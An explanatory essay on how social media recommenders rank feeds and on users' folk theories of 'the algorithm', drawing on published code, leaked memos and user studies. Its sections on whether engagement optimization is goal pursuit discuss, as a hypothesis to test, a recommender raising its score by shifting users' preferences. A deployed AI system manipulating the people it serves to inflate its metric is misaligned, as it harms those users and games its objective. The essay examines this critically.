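# Folk theories of recommender algorithms, and whether engagement optimization is goal pursuit

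## How does a recommender choose what to show, and what could it mean to say it has a goal?

A recommender system, which users often call "the algorithm", is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees on a platform such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or X. Amazon was using one to recommend products in the late 1990s, but social media companies made them central to their feeds only in the 2010s. Users have since formed informal beliefs about how their feeds work, which researchers call folk theories, some of which attribute knowledge and wishes to the algorithm. Some machine learning researchers argue separately that software scored on users' behaviour could raise its score by changing the users. Critics reply that a feed is a sorted list and that people overstate its effects. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what happens when a person opens the app.

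### From opening the app to a ranked feed

The recommender sorts posts by engagement, meaning any score computed from a user's moment-to-moment actions, such as clicks, likes, comments or seconds of watching. Managers also care about other things, such as advertising revenue and whether people will still be using the product next year. But nobody has a good way to measure how showing one post to one user affects these, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). So platforms use engagement as a proxy, since they can see within seconds whether a user responded to a post.

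To build a feed, a recommender first gathers candidate posts. According to Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), Facebook collects all the posts from a user's friends, groups and followed Pages, leaves out those flagged for breaking the rules, and uses a lightweight model to narrow the rest to about 500. X, formerly Twitter, draws on both recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from everyone else, according to the notes to its published code (X, 2026). To search the second pool quickly, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a list of the same length, and the software keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

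For each remaining candidate, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions. X's notes list fifteen, from liking, replying and reposting to muting the author and reporting the post. Meta has more than 100 prediction models for Facebook's feed, including one, built from surveys, that estimates how likely a user is to find a post worth their time. The estimates are based mostly on past behaviour, in particular how people with similar records treated similar posts. The probabilities are usually small. Narayanan notes that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and that even on TikTok the rate is only a little over 5%.

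The software now has to turn many probabilities into one number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

Suppose three posts remain for one user: a friend's photograph of a new dog, an attack on a political party, and a guide to repairing bicycles. A like has a weight of 1, a comment 2, a reshare 3, and hiding the post −10. These weights and the probabilities in the table are fictional.

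| Post | Like | Comment | Reshare | Hide | Score if a comment weighs 2 | Score if a comment weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.265 | 0.505 |
| Political attack | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.130 | 0.610 |
| Bicycle guide | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.220 | 0.300 |

The photograph's initial score is 1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.03 + 3 × 0.005 − 10 × 0.001, or 0.265, so it ranks first, the guide second and the political attack last. If an engineer raises the weight of a comment from 2 to 10, the attack moves from last to first, even though the user, the posts and the model's predictions are unchanged. The attack passes the guide when the weight rises above 3.8 and the photograph when it rises above 6.5.

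X released its actual weights in August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code, gives weights including 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not the number of people who have already taken it, so some readers were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that the predicted probability of one is tiny, and only a large weight lets it affect the order of posts. The figures also go out of date quickly. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows each release, the weight for a like was 0.708 by December, and the penalty for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

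Further rules adjust the order produced by the weighted sum. JOPR found that in the August code, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25% for later posts. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. In the example above, if the political attack came from a stranger, that discount would cut its score from 0.61 to about 0.46 and put the dog post back on top. Another rule can lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place to gather data on it. Separate visibility rules, which are stricter for strangers' posts, then determine whether a post can appear at all. The software selects 50 of a few thousand candidates and shows 35. Facebook makes similar adjustments, for instance to avoid showing several videos in a row.

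X uses language model technology in two parts of this process. Its ranking model borrows its design from Grok-1, xAI's language model, but takes in a record of what someone liked, replied to and shared, and outputs the probabilities of that person's next actions. X also runs a service that classifies posts by subject and checks them for spam and rule-breaking. In December 2026 Mick reported that a Grok-based check was labelling posts that fish for replies, and that, according to notes in the code, predicted replies do not count for such posts. Mick could not confirm that this penalty was live because one switch is missing from the public code. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes more generally that the 2026 releases leave it unclear what part Grok plays in setting priorities.

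X writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, which refers to how the model estimates relevance. People still set the weights and discounts, and in the worked example a weight determined which post the user saw first.

### Two changes of score

Facebook made a change of this kind in January 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour exchanges among friends and family over passive watching, which research had linked to lower well-being. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to show a further motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

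The new measure was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, which draws on the same leak, gives 15 points for an ordinary comment and 30 for one with a photo, video or link. According to Narayanan's reconstruction, the software ranked a feed by multiplying the predicted probability of each interaction by its point value, adding up the products, and adjusting the total for how close the user was to the person posting.

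Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. In 2019 the company's researchers looked at what the formula favoured. An April report described complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the change in ranking. According to a November memo quoted by CBS News, shares and "angry" and "haha" reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news and on misinformation about politics and health. In December a researcher wrote that people were posting ever more outrageous things to draw comments. Users who commented to object did not realize that their comments would lead the system to show them more of the same.

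These findings show what kind of post collected points, but not how much more of it users saw than they would have under the older formula, and the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own conduct. The Cato Institute fairly pointed out that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the five-point reactions added far more points in total to posts that people loved. This is a weaker defence of the heavy weight on comments, because a furious reply and a kind one received the same points. Facebook cut "angry" to 1.5 points and then, in September 2020, to zero. It also reduced a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares, but only for political and health information and in a few countries. Zuckerberg would not launch a wider version if it reduced MSI by much, according to an April 2020 memo that Hagey and Horwitz obtained. A company spokesman denied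 that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions.

Publishers and party staff did much of the adapting in this episode. They saw what scored well and produced more of it, and we can explain this without assuming that the formula had a plan.

YouTube shifted its recommendations from favoring clicks to favoring time watched. Its engineers had told a machine-learning system to maximize clicks, Business Insider reported, and views surged. But a click is weak evidence of what the viewer does next, and videos with misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails drew the clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared recommending videos by clicks to recommending a television show by how many people had flipped past it, and told video makers that time watched would now count for more. Views dropped by 20% at once, YouTube later wrote, but time watched across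 the site went up.

Watch time then turned out to have a similar flaw, since people can spend an evening watching videos and regret it. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime." Few people answer surveys, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given.

### One recommendation or many

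In its 2012 explanation of the change, YouTube said it would account for both the next view and "successive views thereafter" when suggesting videos. A recommender is myopic if engineers optimize it only for the user's response to the current recommendation, and long-horizon if they optimize it for the total of the user's responses over many recommendations.

A viewer might watch one video for ten minutes and then close the app, but watch another for six minutes and be led to watch for nine more afterwards. A myopic system ranks the first video higher because it counts only the time spent on each video, while a long-horizon system ranks the second higher because it also counts the nine minutes that follow. The total is the same whatever the viewer's reason for staying. The second video may have been the first lesson of a good course, or it may have given the viewer a new taste for something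 the site has plenty of.

The published formulas look short-sighted in this sense. The terms in X's weighted sum stand for things a user might do with the post being ranked. Some of Meta's predictions cover later events. One estimates how many further replies a post will get if the user comments, and another estimates whether the user's interaction will encourage a Page's administrator to post more. But these are about what other people will do, and hardly at all about how the user will have changed by next month. Meta says its overall goal is value "in the long-term", but a company can have that goal and still rank each post by the responses it is likely to get right away.

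Engineers also use A/B tests, which are separate from the ranking model, to measure longer-term effects. They give a new set of weights to a random group of users and compare how many of them open the app on later days with how many in a control group do. Most such tests are short, because a company that makes countless changes in six months cannot wait six months for each result. Narayanan reports that in one of the few long tests, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. In another, YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, and watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with leaving them alone. If the ranking had already been maximizing total watch time, the demotion should have reduced it. The increase suggests that the system was doing well on a shorter-term measure but missing some long-term watch time.

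Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward over many steps, is the standard way to train for the longer total directly.

### Aim, objective and goal

Someone who says that a feed wants its users angry could be talking about a company, a formula or a piece of trained software. Facebook's managers had aims in the ordinary sense. They wanted people to feel better and to comment more, and memos can show which aim they put first when the two conflicted.

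MSI was an objective, meaning a quantity that engineers train or tune a system to increase. Increasing an objective can fail to serve the aims behind it, as happened with clicks at YouTube. In a pipeline like X's, training rewards the model for accurately predicting whether a user will reply, not for the reply itself. A separate step then sorts posts by the weighted sum of the predictions. So it is imprecise to say that "the algorithm is trained to maximize engagement," although the whole system, including its weights and tests, does serve to raise engagement.

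The trained policy is the rule a recommender uses to choose items based on its data about a user. On a demanding reading, the policy has a goal if it picks items because of what they will bring about, and would pick different ones if they stopped bringing it about. Tending to raise some number should not be enough, because a price-comparison site that lists the cheapest flight first tends to save its visitors money, and few people would say that the list has that goal. A policy's goal in the demanding sense need not match its training objective. A system trained on watch time might have learned something narrower that happened to go with watch time in the data, such as a preference for certain presenters. Or it might have no goal in this sense, which is close to Narayanan's view that the algorithms are largely limited to finding patterns in behaviour.

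### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments about feeds often slide between three claims:

1. Feeds influence users.
2. The objective rewards influencing them.
3. The system selects items because they influence users.

The political attack in the table shows how they differ. Suppose that reading it makes the user angrier and more likely to comment on similar posts tomorrow. Then the feed has influenced the user, and if the objective counts tomorrow's comments as well as today's, it rewards that influence. But the score of 0.61 has no term for what the user does tomorrow. The post ranked first because of today's predictions, and would have done so even if reading it had not changed the user at all.

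Researchers need experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds to show that feeds influence users, because people who see angry posts may have gone looking for them. A study of nearly 5,000 X users, published in *Nature* in February 2026 and summarized in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), tested how turning on the algorithmic feed affects political attitudes. Behaviour inside the feed is weak evidence that what users want has changed. Someone may click on more cycling videos because the feed now offers more of them, without caring more about cycling. A better test puts both experimental groups back on the same feed and checks whether they still differ.

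The objective rewards influence if some policy that shifts users' preferences would score higher than the best policy that leaves them unchanged. Researchers can check this for an imaginary population with a mathematical model, or for a more complicated one with a simulation. For a real platform, they would have to estimate from its data how easily users' tastes change and how much engagement the new tastes bring. The objective can reward influence even if no system in use has ever found the higher-scoring policy.

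Evidence that a system selects items because they influence users has to come from how the system itself works. Researchers could train two copies of a recommender in simulation, one with users whose tastes change in response to what they see and one with users whose tastes stay fixed, and check whether the first copy learns to choose differently in a way that exploits those changes. With a finished model, they could alter its information about an item's later effects, hold the item's immediate appeal constant, and see whether the ranking changes. Outsiders seldom have a trained model to examine. X released one in May 2026, but it has only two layers and is smaller than the model behind the company's live feed.

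## What do users believe about "the algorithm", and where do the beliefs come from?

Users see the posts that the software picked for their feed, but not the posts it left out or the predictions and weights behind the choice. They have to guess why a post appeared from the feed itself or from what other people say about it. A decade ago, many Facebook users did not know that software was choosing which posts they saw.

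### Friends who never seemed to post

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each participant to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something for all her friends to see, and to say whether it would appear in the participant's own News Feed, as Facebook then called its main feed. The researchers found from this and other questions that 25 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that software was choosing what they saw. These people believed that the feed contained everything their friends posted, and that if they missed a post, they must have scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

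The researchers had built an application called FeedVis to show people what the feed left out. It collected up to a week of posts from all of a participant's friends and displayed them in one column, with a blue background for posts that had appeared in the feed and white for those that had not. A second column beside it held only the blue posts. Another screen grouped friends by the share of their posts that had appeared in the feed, which was 10% or less for the "rarely shown" group.

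Fifteen of the participants who had not known about the filtering were very surprised by the length of the full column. Eleven found they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had assumed that friends who never appeared in the feed did not post, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. Some had taken a friend's absence from the feed as a sign that they were not close. "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person," said one about a woman whose posts had never appeared. Before the study, these people had no folk theory of the algorithm and attributed its effects to their friends.

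Nineteen participants, including some who already knew about the filter, were dissatisfied or even angry when they saw what they had missed. Nine said it was not Facebook's place to decide for them. The researchers then let everyone rearrange the results. Participants moved an average of 43% of their friends to a different group, but switched only 17% of the sampled posts between "shown" and "hidden". Many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings and remarks between other people. By the end, 21 participants had come to appreciate the filter.

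Of the 15 participants who knew about the algorithm, only three had heard about it from other people or the news. Twelve had noticed that they saw some friends far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that with so many posts on Facebook there must be a filter (some gave more than one explanation). All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook showed them how many people each of their posts had reached. All 15 posted at least occasionally, and they opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with about seven times for those who did not know. The two groups did not differ noticeably in years of membership or number of friends.

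Eslami and colleagues conclude that people have to engage actively with an algorithm to learn about it, and that looking at its output is not enough. The evidence is also consistent with awareness leading to engagement, because someone who knows about a filter has a reason to look for its settings. If posting does help people notice filtering, they may now have fewer chances to notice it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) that 49% of adult social media users in the United Kingdom actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. It calls the trend indicative because its survey methods changed.

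Two to six months after the interviews, the researchers emailed the participants, and 30 replied. Twenty-one said they had started trying to steer what they saw. Thirteen had used Facebook's feed settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date. Ten had changed how they dealt with friends. Some of them now liked fewer posts because a like would affect what they saw later, while others liked more to keep seeing a friend's posts. Three people used Facebook less, including one who had quit. Satisfaction with the feed was the same or higher for 24 people and lower for six.

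The follow-up had no comparison group, and people who had changed their habits may have been more likely to reply. Still, it suggests how a belief about a recommender can affect the recommender's data. A model that predicts from past likes gets the same data whether someone liked a cousin's post because it was funny or because they wanted to keep seeing that cousin's posts.

### Awareness in 2025 and 2026

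The 62.5% figure is now out of date. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked American adults on Facebook how well they understood why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not. According to Fortune (2018), 53% said not well and 14% said very well. Only 14% thought ordinary users had a lot of control over their feeds.

In Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), 85% of British internet users surveyed in 2024 said they were aware that sites and apps use algorithms to tailor what people see, up from 81% a year earlier. The share was 90% among people aged 35 to 44 and 78% among those over 65.

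The difference between the two studies' figures does not measure progress, because the studies asked different questions. Ofcom asked whether people had heard of algorithms. The question about Sarah tested whether they would apply the idea to a friend's post in their own feed, which is harder, and a person who has heard of algorithms may still take a friend's silence personally. In 2025 the European consumer group Euroconsumers surveyed 3,351 people aged 12 to 17 in five countries. The Lisbon Council reports that 42% of them said they did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds, though many of these teenagers may know that the algorithms exist.

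People over 65 were the age group least likely to have heard of recommendation algorithms, but they knew the most about how companies collect data on their users. Ofcom asked about four collection methods, such as cookies and smartphone apps. A third of internet users knew of all four, compared with 43% of those over 65 and 19% of those aged 16 to 24. The share of online adults who had heard of companies using cookies to collect information did not grow between 2018 (71%) and 2024 (68%).

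Cybersmile's *Forced Feed* (2026) includes an October 2025 survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the United Kingdom. Forty percent said they did not understand how social media algorithms work, and 36% felt in control of theirs. Half had taken action to change their feed after seeing something harmful or unwanted. Cybersmile is a charity that campaigns for users to have more control, and 65% of respondents agreed that they would like more control. That last figure is less informative than the others, because few people object to more control when a survey offers it.

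*When knowing more means doing less* (2025) reports a survey of young American adults in which those who knew more about algorithms worried more about misinformation and about feeds that only repeat a person's existing views, but did less to counter either. The survey was taken at one time, so we can't tell from it whether knowledge made people cynical or cynical people read more about algorithms.

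### What people think the algorithm does

The researchers asked the participants in Champaign to describe any patterns they saw while looking through FeedVis. In *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) sorted the explanations of 40 Facebook users, apparently the same people, into ten folk theories. The personal engagement theory is that people see more of the friends and kinds of post they interact with. The global popularity theory is that posts with many likes and comments are shown to more people. Some participants thought Facebook balanced different types of friends or content, and some thought it selected posts at random. The most expansive theory, the "Eye of Providence", is that Facebook is all-seeing.

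The researchers wanted to know whether people reason better about an automated system when its designers leave "seams" showing. Seams are visible hints about what the automation is doing, like the white posts in the FeedVis column, and most feeds hide them. Participants who saw the seams quickly came up with theories and made plans based on them. But this kind of seam shows only the result, so someone who finds out that the feed dropped a cousin's posts still has to guess why, and may guess quickly and wrongly.

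Some platforms, such as Instagram and LinkedIn, have also started to tell users why they are seeing certain recommended posts. These explanations give users a ready-made theory that comes from the company itself. Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, surveyed 515 American adults about which of these explanations they found in their own feeds and what they thought of them.

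People also have theories about algorithms they have never used. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would rank tweets by relevance instead of showing them in order of time. The report set off a five-day protest under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, though DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) describe it as false in *Algorithms ruin everything*. They collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the protest. Human coders classified 10,050 of them, and software trained on those labels classified the rest, with similar results. Of the hand-coded tweets, 68% were negative and 77 were positive.

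DeVito and colleagues counted a tweet as expressing a folk theory even if it only gave an opinion about what an algorithm would lead to. By this broad standard, 2,321 of the hand-coded tweets, or 23%, contained one. They called a theory operational if it included a basis on which the algorithm would choose tweets, and abstract if it did not.

| Theory | Type | What the algorithm will do | Tweets |
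|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Abstract | Affect the timeline in some unspecified way | 778 |
| Opposition | Abstract | Do away with the chronological timeline | 713 |
| Comparison | Abstract | Make Twitter work like another platform, often Facebook | 113 |
| Popularity | Operational | Favour popular posts or accounts | 270 |
| Platform-directed | Operational | Show what Twitter wants people to see | 266 |
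| Relevance | Operational | Use data about a user to select what that user supposedly wants | 181 |

About 69% of the theories were abstract. This is weak evidence that the protesters had nothing more specific in mind, because a tweet could hold only 140 characters and many people used theirs to swear at the company. But researchers who look only for beliefs about mechanisms will probably miss many other beliefs, since someone who writes that algorithms ruin everything is aware of algorithms and has expectations about them.

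The researchers also found that specific theories tended to go with specific complaints. Among the tweets with a theory, 68.5% of those attributing the change to money were platform-directed, while 46.7% of those expressing general anger were generic. DeVito and colleagues suggest that a more detailed theory may help people make a complaint that a company can act on. I would expect some of this link anyway, because both labels came from the same short text, and a user who calls the change a cash grab is also saying whom the algorithm will serve.

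Ytre-Arne and Moe proposed another list in 2020, which was about algorithms in the media more broadly. Their five theories are that algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible and exploitative. In ordinary language, people think that algorithms box them in, are useful, reduce them to something crude, are hard to get hold of, or take advantage of them. Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, interviewed 20 active Instagram users of various ages and nationalities. They found versions of all five, and added three:

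- Controllable: users believe that they can influence or manage their algorithm.
- Representative: users think a feed reflects a person's interests and identity, and take other people's feeds as clues to what those people are like.
- Influential: users think algorithms shape what they perceive, believe and do.

Anyone who holds the influential theory accepts that feeds influence people, but holding it is not evidence that they do.

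Adding these lists together makes little sense. The ten theories from Facebook are mostly guesses about why certain posts appeared, the Twitter theories are expectations about a future system, and Ytre-Arne and Moe's labels are closer to judgments. The lists also overlap, since popularity is on both the Facebook and Twitter lists. One person could easily believe that Instagram responds to likes and that this is both practical and exploitative.

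Interviews can show what kinds of belief exist, but they are a poor way to measure how common each one is. If one user in 50 holds a certain theory, the chance that none of 20 randomly chosen interviewees holds it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 40 interviewees it is still about 45%. Even with a random sample, the share of unaware Facebook users in the 2015 study would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The sample was not random, because the researchers set quotas to roughly match the American population in sex, age, race and social class, and 21 of the 40 participants worked or studied at the University of Illinois. *What's the Folk Theory?* (French and Hancock, 2017) gathered metaphors for feeds from 3,375 people, but studies that large leave less room to ask someone how a belief came about.

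### Watching, asking and guessing

DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, most of them students, to learn how people work out who will see their posts. As each person talked about Facebook, Instagram or Twitter, the interviewer noted every factor the person thought might matter. The interviewer then put these factors on index cards and asked the person to arrange them into a model of how the platform worked. Finally, the interviewer provided a second set of cards, with factors from earlier research such as location and celebrity, and let the person revise the model.

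Twenty-five of the 28 participants based their beliefs at least partly on what they had seen on the platform. One participant's brother liked pictures of cats, and his Instagram Explore page was full of them, along with an occasional wrestling video. The participant attributed the wrestling videos to an old like on a post featuring John Cena. Another participant noticed that Facebook had a button for seeing less of a certain kind of content, and concluded that the kind of content must affect the ranking.

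This reasoning is sensible, but it is hard to rule out other explanations by watching a single feed. An exchange student from Singapore decided that Instagram ignored location, because posts by friends in the United States did not appear ahead of posts by friends at home. But the student may have been closer to the friends in Singapore and liked more of their posts, which could have hidden the effect of location.

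Half of the participants combined their own observations with outside information, including news articles, help pages and, above all, friends. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected Facebook's feed. Years later, her boyfriend mentioned that he had not seen a certain post, and explained that Facebook filters by how often people like each other's posts. She took his explanation, which he had got from Reddit, as confirmation.

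Participants who relied only on information from the platform all scored above average on a test of internet skills, while those who relied only on outside information all scored below average. DeVito and colleagues suggest that less skilled users need other people to explain what they cannot work out for themselves. One participant, for instance, did not learn how far Facebook's tags could spread a post until an annoyed friend called to complain. The idea is plausible, but going by the reported percentages, only about three people relied on outside information alone.

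Creators who earn money from their posts get much of their outside information about the algorithm from gossip. They compare figures, pass on rumours of changes and copy whatever seems to have worked for others. Better information does not necessarily end this, since some readers misunderstood even the weights that X published.

People fill the remaining gaps with guesses about motives. One Instagram user in the 2018 study put celebrities and verified accounts near the top of their model, reasoning that those accounts' posts make money for the company. The same user thought Instagram boosts people who haven't posted for a while, as if to welcome them back, and had noticed getting more likes after a break. The user's theory also included popularity and location. DeVito and colleagues found such mixtures in most of their interviews, whereas earlier work had tended to treat each belief as a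 separate theory.

Most participants did not hold their theories very firmly. The researchers rated 17 of the 28 as malleable and eight as rigid, and could not classify the other three. One participant claimed to understand only 10 to 20% of how Facebook's feed worked, and tripled the number of factors in their model after seeing the new cards. Another first stated a theory as fact, then called it a guess when the interviewer pressed. But one person rejected every new card and repeatedly said they trusted their own observations. People with rigid theories tended to rely on what they had seen on the platform. The method probably makes theories look somewhat more flexible than they are in daily life, because an interviewer who hands someone new cards implies that the cards matter.

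People also keep theories that help them, whether or not the theories are correct. A student who had moved from India to the United States wanted friends at home to see photographs of their new life, but the photographs got little attention at first. While searching Instagram for a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, began adding them to posts, and got more attention from the right people. DeVito and colleagues call a theory like this "good enough" because it helps the person reach a goal. Finding out whether it is accurate takes a different kind of study. Users can rarely see what would have happened if they had posted differently. Eslami and colleagues mention teenagers who added product names to their Facebook posts because they believed commercial words ranked higher. If a post with a brand name did well, the teenager had no copy without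 the name to compare it with.

### When a theory stops working

*Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) begins with an imaginary queer woman who has moved to a new city. She relies on the local queer community on Facebook, where she also keeps in touch with an intolerant family that does not know she is queer. She believes that Facebook works out what a post is about and sends it to people who have liked similar things, so she fills her queer posts with tags and keywords that she expects to keep them from her relatives. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something.

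Most earlier research described folk theories at a single moment or followed professionals, such as influencers, as they adapted. DeVito studied ordinary users over time, giving 25 LGBTQ+ participants online prompts over seven weeks and then interviewing them. DeVito chose this group to see how theories get revised, because people who risk harassment or worse if the wrong person sees a post have more reason than most to watch for changes. For the same reason, they probably revise their theories more often than typical users do.

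Before revising a theory, a user has to notice that something has changed, and platforms give few clues. Many changes are small or unannounced, and a post can also do badly because it was dull or because people were on holiday. DeVito therefore defines a change as any difference that a user perceives and thinks may matter, whether or not the company has altered anything. This suits a study of behaviour, since people adapt to what they believe has happened. The #RIPTwitter protesters, for example, were reacting to a change that, on DeVito and colleagues' account, Twitter did not make. A user can also mistake a run of bad luck for a change and abandon a sound theory.

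How sophisticated the participants' theorizing was affected how they adapted, and DeVito proposes a scale of "theorization complexity" to describe this. Their existing relationship with the platform and with the change in question also affected how they adapted. DeVito calls a user's general sense of a platform its "perceived platform spirit". Two people who notice the same drop in likes may therefore draw different conclusions, depending partly on what they already thought of the company.

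DeVito argues that courses in "algorithmic literacy" should teach people to keep forming and revising theories instead of giving them a fixed list of facts. X's weights changed within months of their release, which supports this argument. But the feed gives people so little feedback that it is less clear how well they can learn by revising their theories. DeVito also notes that users often do not separate a change in the algorithm from the actions of the company as a whole. A person who distrusts Facebook may think it deliberately reduced their audience, while someone else would blame a software fault.

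## Do users think the algorithm has aims of its own?

Someone who says that Instagram "wants" people to post more may mean that the software has a purpose, that the company running it does, or only that frequent posts get seen. Other users attribute the purpose to people they know, such as a friend who keeps sending them videos. Researchers have recorded all of these views but have seldom checked how literally people hold them.

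### Assistants, observers and black boxes

French and Hancock collected metaphors for Facebook and Twitter from 3,375 people, then looked for the beliefs behind them. In a second study, of 1,547 people, they used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups metaphors the same people tend to accept and treats each group as a sign of one underlying belief. They repeated the analysis with 1,597 people and arrived at four main folk theories for both platforms: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box.

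An assistant and an observer both suggest a mind, although an assistant works towards someone else's goals. A transparent platform just lets posts through. The corporate black box suggests a company that hides how it pursues its goals, in which case the software need not have any of its own.

French and Hancock chose the labels, and a person who compares Twitter to a spy doesn't necessarily think the software is curious. The factor analysis also grouped metaphors rather than people, so the same user may think of Facebook as an assistant when it finds an old friend and as a corporate black box when it shows an advertisement.

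### A buddy that watches, or a machine to train

For *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (2020), Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues interviewed 30 Spotify users in Costa Rica and held four focus groups with 22 others. They asked the focus groups to draw how Spotify worked.

Some participants personified Spotify, calling it "my little buddy" and drawing it with eyes, arms and a smile. They believed it watched everything they did on the service, and tended to accept this in exchange for good recommendations. One engineer said it always knew what he wanted, whether he was sad, upset or happy. When the recommendations became too insistent, participants called it "a very annoying dude" or a stalker, and one man called it a demon that takes control of everything.

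Others described a machine, such as "a feedback control system", and drew boxes and circles. They expected it to become more precise if they gave it the right feedback, for instance by tapping the heart button or playing certain music over and over.

The two theories led people to assign responsibility differently. Those who saw the algorithm as a machine thought users had to keep training it to get good recommendations. Those who saw it as a social being felt that its power was hard to escape. They sometimes gave in to it and sometimes resisted by ignoring its suggestions or choosing all their songs in advance.

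But both groups listed the same inputs: listening habits, moods and the features of the music. They disagreed about how Spotify combined these. The people who personified it thought it looked for what was typical of listeners like them, while the others thought it focused on each individual. Software could do either without having a mind.

Some participants noticed that they were personifying Spotify. After others in a focus group had called it "someone very intense" and a stalker, a student named Gloriana said she wouldn't want to humanize it, but the alternative she suggested, "online hacker," is also a person. Another participant, Maria, thought Spotify was friendly only for profit. She said he laughs along with her but "is not feeling anything behind that smile." Maria calls Spotify "he" but describes him as having no feelings and a company's motives, which is close to describing the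 company itself.

Siles and colleagues recruited self-described heavy users, most of them well educated, so casual listeners may think about Spotify differently or hardly at all. The number of theories also depends on how finely researchers sort the answers. *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories*, also about Spotify users, lists seven theories.

### Videos that seem meant for the viewer

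TikTok users sometimes say the software knew things about them that they did not know themselves. Heggestad's *Coming Out through Algorithms* discusses articles with titles like "TikTok Thinks I'm Gay", whose writers say the For You page, the app's main recommended feed, revealed their sexuality to them. Heggestad argues that such accounts emphasize the technology and leave out much else that was involved.

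*In FYP We Trust* (Cotter, DeCook and colleagues, 2022) describes a more mystical version, which it calls algorithmic conspirituality. "Conspirituality" already meant a mixture of conspiracy theory and new age spirituality in which nothing happens by accident and everything is connected. In the algorithmic kind, a person finds deep personal meaning in a recommended video and takes its arrival as a kind of cosmic intervention delivered by the algorithm.

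In one example, a woman tells viewers that they asked her for a reminder when they needed it, and that the reminder is not to live in fear. She points out that she added no hashtags, caption or music, which makes it seem more remarkable that the video has reached anyone. The top comment is from someone who had stopped working a month earlier, was worried about money, and found the timing "immaculate". A viewer of another video, about avoiding miserable people, had just been insulted by someone she used to look up to, and took the video as proof that TikTok had heard the conversation.

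Comments like these can appear even if the software has no information about anyone's job. One possible explanation is selection. Suppose TikTok shows the reminder to 100,000 people, and one in 200 of them has recently left a job. The timing will seem uncanny to those 500 people, who have the most reason to comment, while most of the other 99,500 scroll past. The software may also have reasonably predicted from the videos someone had been watching that the reminder would interest them.

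Cotter and colleagues expect people to vary in how sincere they are. Some viewers may believe that the algorithm has mystical powers, while others may only overestimate how much it can infer from data. Some creators may be using the format to sell things, as in a sponsored post for a Sephora and Kohl's sweepstakes. When the actress Natalie Morales captioned a video "If you're seeing this the algorithm wants you to follow your dream", she could have meant it sincerely, as a joke or as a friendly way to address strangers. The researchers chose their three main examples from videos they had saved from their own feeds, so the study illustrates this way of talking but doesn't measure how many people believe it.

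### Feeds that seem to hold some people back

Other TikTok users believe that the algorithm works against them. Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 US users for *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* who thought it actively suppressed content related to certain identities, including those based on race, body size, disability, class, sexuality and political activism. The researchers call this the "identity strainer" theory. Participants resisted individually and collectively, and some changed their behaviour so that the algorithm's picture of them would better match how they saw themselves.

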